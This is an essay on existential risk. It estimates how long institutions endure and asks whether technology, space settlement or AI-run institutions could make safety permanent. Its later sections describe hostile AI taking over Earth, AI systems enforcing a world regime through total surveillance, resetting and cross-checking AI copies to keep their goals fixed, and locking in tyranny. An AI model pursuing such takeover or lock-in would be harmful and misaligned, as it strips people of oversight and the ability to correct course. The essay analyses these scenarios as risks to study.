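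Near misses are much better at revealing a high risk than at confirming a very low one. NASA could have learned from damaged O-rings that its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong, but no number of undamaged O-rings would have proved the estimate right. Near misses also reveal little about dangers that don't occur in milder forms.

Even aviation's rate of improvement would have to continue for a very long time to keep the total risk low. Suppose annual existential risk started at Stern's 0.1% and fell by 7% a year, as the risk per boarding has. If it kept falling at that rate forever, the risks for all future years would add up to only about 1.4%. If it stopped falling after fifty years, it would stay at about 0.0027% a year, which would add less than 3% over the next thousand years but make catastrophe almost certain within a million.

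## How long international organisations, constitutions and states last

Air travel stays safe because regulators, accident investigators and reporting systems keep working. Many protections against larger dangers also last only as long as some institution provides them, since someone has to inspect the freezers that store smallpox virus and sample the air for CFCs. Scholars have enough records to estimate how long institutions usually last.

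### International organisations

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ended by 2015. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that international organisations hardly ever end. Each organisation in the data had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, so two-country treaties such as New START are not included.

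She counted an organisation as ended if its treaty had expired, its members had dissolved it, another organisation had replaced or absorbed it, or it had been inactive for more than ten years. The organisations that ended lasted 23 years on average. That average leaves out the survivors, so it is not the life expectancy of a new organisation.

The share of existing organisations that ended in each decade is a better basis for a yearly rate. It was 29% in the 1940s, or about 3.4% a year, and 5% in the 1980s, or about 0.5% a year. It rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Multiplying the survival rates for each decade from the 1910s to the 2000s gives an organisation a 16% chance of lasting all ten decades, equivalent to a constant 1.9% or so chance of ending each year. In the earlier example, an institution that halved Stern's rate and had a 1% chance of ending each year added about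 48 years to humanity's expected survival. With a 1.9% chance, it would add about 26 years.

International organisations have tended to last longest when they had many members, a worldwide reach and technical work. Of the 47 that existed when the First World War began, 16 had ended by 1929. Nine of the 12 European organisations ended, but only four of the 25 global ones. Both security organisations ended, compared with two of the 19 technical ones. The bodies that coordinate the world's post and telecommunications survived and still exist.

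A large membership may be partly a result of success, because effective organisations attract members. In a sample of 150 organisations, Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of whether an organisation ended without a replacement. Treaty clauses meant to add flexibility had no effect on survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, found that withdrawals do not generally raise the risk that an organisation will end, although the departure of a founding member does.

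The risk also depends on an organisation's age. It is highest in the first three decades and levels off at around age 50. A mixture of fragile and sturdy organisations would show the same fall, because the fragile ones would tend to end first, so the pattern does not prove that organisations become sturdier as they age.

An organisation can also survive without doing much. The political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations and classed only about half as functioning. Nearly 40% were what she calls zombies, which keep their names but show minimal activity, and the rest were dead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites Gray's example of the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Dormant organisations can therefore revive, but a monitoring agency would give no protection during eighteen years of inactivity. If Gray's proportions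 held for all 343 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts as surviving, only about 200 of the original 561 would still be functioning.

### Constitutions and ordinary laws

A government might try to protect a safeguard by writing it into the constitution, but most constitutions do not last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 new national constitutions since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The paper estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50, which implies that about 3.3% end each year. Their average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 years since.

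Elkins's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives lower yearly rates, with about 2.7% of constitutions ending at age 15, the peak, and about 2.0% at age 50. These figures come from *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, but they do not fit that book's finding that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, which would require an average rate of about 3.6% a year. The survival finding is probably a safer guide.

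Constitutions last much longer when they are easier to amend. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues argue that leaders who can adjust the rules have less reason to throw them out. A safeguard written into the constitution may not last as long, though, because an amendment that helps the constitution survive could also remove the safeguard.

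Ordinary laws can last a long time. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in American state referendums since 1900. Chance largely decides which side wins a very close vote, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Voters or legislators had later adopted many of the policies that had barely failed.

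The first figure implies that a policy has about a 0.2% chance of disappearing each year. The gap between the two figures measures how much difference the original vote still makes. It shrinks quickly at first, as failed policies pass on later attempts, and then levels off at about 40 percentage points. This is evidence against Muñoz Morán's suspicion that risk reductions rarely persist for more than 50 years, at least for laws of this kind. It also helps answer his question of how much credit to claim for an action that someone else might have taken later.

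Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention after the vote, so nobody gets around to repealing them. He found that policies likely to attract renewed interest persisted less. Many safeguards against existential risk are of that kind. Nuclear arms limits and rules on pathogen research come up again with each new administration or crisis, and powerful groups have continuing reasons to change them.

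### States

Laws and constitutions also depend on the state that enforces them. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis to estimate the hazard rate for states at each age and test whether they become more likely to end as they get older.

Samuel Arbesman found that the risk of ending did not depend on age in 42 ancient empires. They lasted about 220 years on average, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.45% a year. In a later study of 324 premodern states from a span of five thousand years, Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last far longer than the rest. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia lasted at most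 about 300 years.

The researchers suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity might gradually weaken a state, until it falls to a drought or invasion that it would once have survived. They have not shown which of these makes the risk rise with age. A mixture of fragile and sturdy states cannot explain the rise.

The way historians date and define states might explain part of it. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its institutions could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. A regime that collapsed when its founder died might therefore not count, and leaving such cases out would make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also excluded 30 cases with doubtful dates or status, including Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about a thousand years.

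Many of the dates are uncertain, and an ending was not always a disaster. In the data, a change of dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire, can count as the end of a state. The dataset's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Seshat, a second database of 291 societies, gave similar results, according to the website Resilience. Kemp had used Seshat as one of his sources, so this support is only partly independent.

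### A safeguard for a thousand years

The table converts these findings into rough yearly rates and shows the chance of lasting 1,000 years if each rate stayed constant.

| Institution | Evidence | Yearly rate of ending | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitution | 19% left at age 50 | 3.3% | practically zero |
| International organisation | Decades from the 1910s to the 2000s | 1.9% | about 1 in 100 million |
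| International organisation founded before 1900 | 11 of 24 left in 2015 | at most 0.7% | at least 1 in 900 |
| Ancient empire | Average life of 220 years | 0.45% | about 1% |
| American state policy | Just under 80% in force after a century | 0.2% | about 10% |

An institution has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if its yearly risk of ending is about 0.07%. A typical international organisation would have to become about 27 times as durable to reach that level.

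Most of these figures are extrapolated far beyond a short record. The oldest existing international organisation, the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine, dates from 1815, and the constitutional data begin in 1789. Only the data on states cover periods long enough to observe a thousand-year lifespan. The American policies come from one unusually stable country, and they could hardly outlast it. None of the evidence covers institutions run by AI.

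Assuming a constant rate may also be too pessimistic for organisations, since their risk falls with age. Suppose an organisation faced the average rate for its first century and only 0.1% a year after that. It would have a 16% chance of surviving the first century and a 41% chance of surviving the next nine, or about 6% overall. Even if the risk after the first century were zero, the early risk would still rule out an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

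### When a successor takes over

A safeguard can outlive the organisation that first provided it. When governments dissolved the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the UN's refugee agency continued much of its work. Russia similarly took over the Soviet Union's nuclear treaty obligations. A thousand-year safeguard might therefore need a long series of institutions, each taking over before the protection lapses.

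Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data allow a rough test of this idea. Of the 218 organisations that ended, 61 had a formal successor and 40 merged with another organisation or became part of one. If the work continued in all 101 cases, the yearly rate at which a function ended would be about 0.9% instead of 1.9%, and a function's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 12,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, about 96% of endings would need a successor that kept the function going. The actual share was 46%, and even that is a generous estimate, because she counted a succession only when the membership, mandate or function had changed significantly.

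Successors are also least common among security organisations, where they may be most needed to limit existential risk. Security organisations usually dissolve or fall into disuse, whereas technical organisations are often merged or replaced because governments still want the work done. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that security organisations are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. Her earlier analysis estimates that their risk is almost four times as high as that of technical organisations when successions and mergers count as survival. An asteroid-tracking network is more like a technical organisation, and a weapons inspectorate is more like a security one.

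A new constitution also keeps only part of the one it replaces. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutions before and after a change. The correlation was 0.98 when a country amended its constitution and 0.53 when it replaced it (1 would be a perfect match). A new constitution might keep an existing safeguard, but replacement puts the safeguard at much greater risk than an ordinary amendment does.

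Even when an organisation has a successor, there may be a long gap before it takes over. The First World War halted an international project to standardise the names of drugs, and the World Health Organization took over that function only after 1948. The timing of such gaps makes them more dangerous, because organisations end most often around major wars and upheavals, when the risk from weapons is likely to be highest. The United Nations formally took over several functions of the League of Nations in 1946, after the war that the League had failed to prevent. If the danger were spread evenly over time, a thirty-year lapse in a safeguard that halves Stern's rate would add only about 0.015 to the hazard summed over a thousand years.

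## Whether future technology could make safety permanent

If international organisations keep ending at their average historical rate, each has about a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a thousand years. Some researchers think future technology could make lasting safety much more likely, either by removing the worst dangers or by making it possible to build institutions that don't decay.

### Shulman's seven reasons

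The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. The table pairs each of his seven reasons with a doubt about it.

| Development | Danger it would reduce | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and advanced technology | Natural disasters | These are already a tiny share of the estimated risk |
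| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation | Natural and engineered diseases | Attackers can design around known defences |
| Technology that lets neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter | Nuclear war between other countries | A wider war could hit the neutral countries too |
| Cheap local production | Collapse of supply chains | The same machines might make weapons |
| Space settlement | Disasters on one planet | Some dangers could spread between planets |
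| AI that shares human goals | AI that does not | The defence might have to work every time |
| Treaties enforced by AI | War with weapons of mass destruction | Bad rules could last as long as good ones |

Shulman gives each reason in one sentence, without dates or estimates. The sixth and seventh matter most, because Ord attributes 60% of this century's risk to AI and much of the rest to deliberate or careless human action.

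Another commenter doubted that friendly AI could reliably stop attacks by hostile AI, and thought this danger alone might add 1% to 5% to the risk of extinction each century. At those rates, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be between 37% and 0.6%. A reply points out that a hostile AI could grow explosively today because it would have few competitors. The solar system has room for trillions of AI systems per living person. If friendly ones had already filled it, a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered, and AI police would probably catch it early. One participant put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, which would give humanity a 99% chance of lasting another million years. This depends on friendly systems filling the solar system before a hostile AI emerges, and on those systems not all having the same hidden flaw.

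The post itself argues the opposite, that old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. Its author therefore expects humanity to last only about another 8,200 years. A commenter adds that the danger grows with the number of people who can cause it. A risk that is acceptable with ten high-security laboratories may be too high with a hundred. Going from two nuclear rivals to twenty would increase the number of hostile pairs from one to 190.

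### A technological ceiling

Ord has suggested that new dangers may run out because technology has a ceiling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar limit, reached when society has discovered essentially everything it can. He expects progress to slow before then, as less remains to discover.

If each major discovery carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a hundred remain, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving them all. Slowing the pace of discovery would help even if the number of possible discoveries were unlimited. If the next discovery came in 100 years and each later gap were twice as long as the one before, there would be only 23 discoveries in a billion years, and the chance of surviving them would be 79%.

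A technological ceiling would end the transition risks from new technology, but it would leave the state risks from everything already invented. If one of those inventions let a small group destroy civilisation, people would have to live with that risk permanently, with no hope of inventing a defence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper on this possibility, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, as *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* explains. White balls are technologies that greatly improve people's lives. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

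Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible acts, no global authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

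The remedy depends on the type of vulnerability. If anyone could build a devastating weapon at home, governments would need to detect and stop people before they used it. If a new weapon gave states a strong reason to strike first, or if many small harms added up to a disaster, the world would need stronger global governance.

The policing might have to be almost perfect. If one person in a billion tried to use such a weapon each year, a world of eight billion people would face eight attempts a year. To bring the annual risk down to one in a million, the police could let through only one attempt in eight million. Surveillance on that scale would give governments enormous power to oppress people.

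Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing much risk of extinction. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

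The order of inventions also matters. If cheap sterilisation and disease detection arrive before cheap tools for designing viruses, the same knowledge of viruses will be less dangerous. Governments and funders can influence that order, but they can't foresee every danger they will need to defend against.

### Whether humanity will become wiser

Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord agrees and says he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. He hopes that humanity as a whole will mature and develop virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individual people change little.

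Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would make the risk fall so far. He adds that if new technology explains why risk is high today, still more powerful technology might be expected to raise it further.

Thorstad tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues. Greater unity would lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But many people already live in countries with at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would make those governments' constituencies at most twenty times as large and existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. Greater patience would give future generations more weight, and some countries already have commissioners or citizens' assemblies for this purpose. He doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

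Pessimists need risk to fall by much more than a factor of 20. Going from 20% a century to 0.1% requires a 200-fold reduction, and reaching one in a million requires a 200,000-fold one. But Thorstad's calculation probably understates the benefit of unity. A united world would put a higher priority on preventing war, and having no rival armies could also remove some of its causes. It would still have to stop terrorists and prevent accidents, and nobody has shown how greater wisdom would do that reliably.

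### Settling other planets

Sandberg and Armstrong's result about backup copies applies to human settlements only where dangers strike them independently. The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* sorts threats by how far they could spread.

| Possible reach | Examples | Effect of settling further away |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war | People on other planets could survive |
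| One or a few star systems | Exploding stars, powerful beam weapons | People in distant systems could survive |
| A galaxy or more | Hostile superintelligence, self-replicating machines, vacuum decay | Little or no protection |

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which space changes to a more stable state, destroying all matter as the change spreads at the speed of light. The post gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible, but this is a personal guess.

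Thorstad accepts that space settlement could greatly reduce natural risks, but these make up only about 0.06% of Ord's estimate of existential risk for the century. Even if settlements also removed the risks from climate change and nuclear war, each of which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, that estimate would fall by about 1.3%. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over Earth would fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. People many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading disaster, but he doesn't expect humanity to settle that far apart for many millennia.

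MacAskill thinks the process could start much sooner. He estimates that launching small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would use only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The spacecraft could carry AI and robots to build industry there. Even near the speed of light, the journey to the nearest star would take more than four years, and crossing the galaxy would take about 100,000 years.

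Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that some settlements could protect themselves by breaking off contact. A dangerous computer program or ideology has to reach people willing to receive it, and some groups would probably leave Earth to avoid such influences. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a few survived. Commenters objected that a hostile AI could send machines instead of messages, and that any colony within the solar system would be close enough to attack. A colony on a barren planet would also need advanced technology to keep its people alive, so it could not easily give up the technology that might threaten it.

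The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks space settlement would add to the danger, and Rendall quotes his picture of the solar system as a "Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that long distances would give defenders time to prepare and leave settlements with less to fight over. Beam weapons would strike at the speed of light, but one commenter cites an estimate that they could hit a target that can react only if it is within about one light-second, less than the distance to the moon. The danger of war may therefore be greatest while settlements are still close together and depend on one another.

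More settlements also mean more people who might cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Suppose there are 1,000 settlements, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a local accident in any year. The chance of losing them all in the same year is practically zero. But if each also has a one-in-a-million chance a year of releasing something that kills everyone everywhere, the total risk is about 0.1% a year, as high as Stern's rate for Earth. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* concludes that humanity needs effective governance across the galaxy before it sets out, perhaps with AI systems monitoring every settlement.

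The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He thinks the fears of conflict are exaggerated, and worries that taking them too seriously will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. He is surely right that staying on Earth is fatal over billions of years, because the sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, but that leaves plenty of time to make settlement safer first.

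### Institutions run by AI

Shulman develops the AI part of his case with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not argue that this is likely or desirable.

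#### Preserving the goal

A written constitution leaves gaps, and later readers fill them with their own views. An AI institution could instead store a whole mind that understood its founders' intentions in detail, then start a fresh copy and ask it whenever a new question arose. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

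Computers can protect stored information from random damage by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With five it is about one in 100,000, and with nine about one in 80 million. After each check, the computer repairs the damaged copies. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

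The same method works for calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes into the next. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. All of this requires errors to be independent, so the institution would also keep copies far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

#### Carrying it out

Storing a goal perfectly is useless if the AI systems that act on it do not share it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that advanced AI has the goals its designers intend, but Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would face an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI, and if it already dominated the world, it could ban competing systems and use slow, expensive methods to inspect and test its own.

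The AI systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might gradually change their goals. The institution could respond in several ways:

- It could regularly reset systems to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested.
- It could have less experienced copies supervise the ones that had learned more.
- For important decisions, it could give many fresh copies the facts in different orders and compare their answers.
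- If some idea kept changing the systems' goals, it could keep them away from that idea, or even halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

Majority voting protects against random drift but not against a flaw that every copy shares. If the original AI misunderstood its goal, all the copies would make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about the other two, and can't rule out every source of drift. They also note that repeatedly testing and resetting AI systems could be a serious moral wrong if the systems have morally important interests.

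#### Preventing disruption

The third step assumes that the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power. Local disasters could not destroy it because it would have copies elsewhere. A huge eruption or impact threatens people mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, a human-level AI could watch each person constantly. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that enough computing power for this cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year per person. They cite evidence that the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between about $14,600 and $290. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could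 build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or escape into space.

They are least sure about cyberattacks, since a single attack might do more damage when power is so centralised. Alien civilisations could also be stronger than the institution, though the best models they know of suggest that humanity won't see one for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

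#### Why earlier regimes failed

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the short lives of past states are weak evidence against their proposal, because AGI could remove the main causes of failure.

| Cause | Example | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One institution dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems do not age, and copies replace any that fail |
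| New technology and ideas | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The institution is too powerful for newcomers to overtake |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop it | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

Some of these causes matter more than others. An unpublished analysis by Sandberg found that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they did not age. Keeping leaders alive would therefore do little to preserve the institution unless it also dealt with rebellion and foreign enemies.

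The proposal depends most on global dominance, which no past state has achieved. MacAskill describes an alternative in which rival countries bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AI. Each country would need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides obeyed the treaty. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on a much simpler inspection system. However, inspectors who could read an AI's goals directly would have a tool weapons inspectors have never had.

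An institution could become permanent in stages. Rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would cover more than a million years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all seventeen would be 42%.

### Locking in a mistake

The methods that could preserve a ban on dangerous weapons could also preserve a tyranny forever. That would be an existential catastrophe, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be one. Error correction would preserve the founders' moral mistakes along with their good intentions, and an institution that suppressed new ideas might never discover those mistakes.

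MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are also unusually likely to be cruel. Such a dictatorship might not need secret police, because its rulers could design later generations to approve of it. This would remove one of the main ways past tyrannies have ended.

Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable state, but extinction and permanent tyranny are stable too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the world has a 1% chance of becoming permanently safe, a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance of permanent tyranny. Its chance of eventually becoming safe is 1 divided by 1.6, or 62.5%. If the three annual chances were equal, the chance of eventual safety would be one in three, however long the process took.

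Founding a permanent institution is therefore a transition risk. If it had a 10% chance of locking in something terrible and removed all other risk afterwards, founding it would carry as much risk as about 105 years at Stern's rate. If delay could halve that chance to 5%, it would be worth waiting up to about 54 years. This holds only if people could keep control of the decision while they waited, which they might not be able to do during a race to build AGI.

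An institution that protects humanity from extinction could also make the future permanently worse without ruining it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which extends MacAskill's argument, gives the example of a world government that cuts this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but makes every future century 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be. With it, the figure is 95%, so the safer choice is worse. The result depends on how long the danger would otherwise last. If the 1% risk returned every century for six centuries or more, and the government prevented it each time, the government would be the better choice.

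One remedy is to make an institution resist all changes except those people have good reason to want, such as changes that result from a democratic vote or careful moral reflection. *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends sharing power widely, delaying irreversible decisions and requiring countries to renew major treaties. But measures that let people correct mistakes also let them abandon good safeguards. A treaty that came up for renewal every 50 years, with a 95% chance of renewal each time, would have only a 38% chance of lasting a thousand years.
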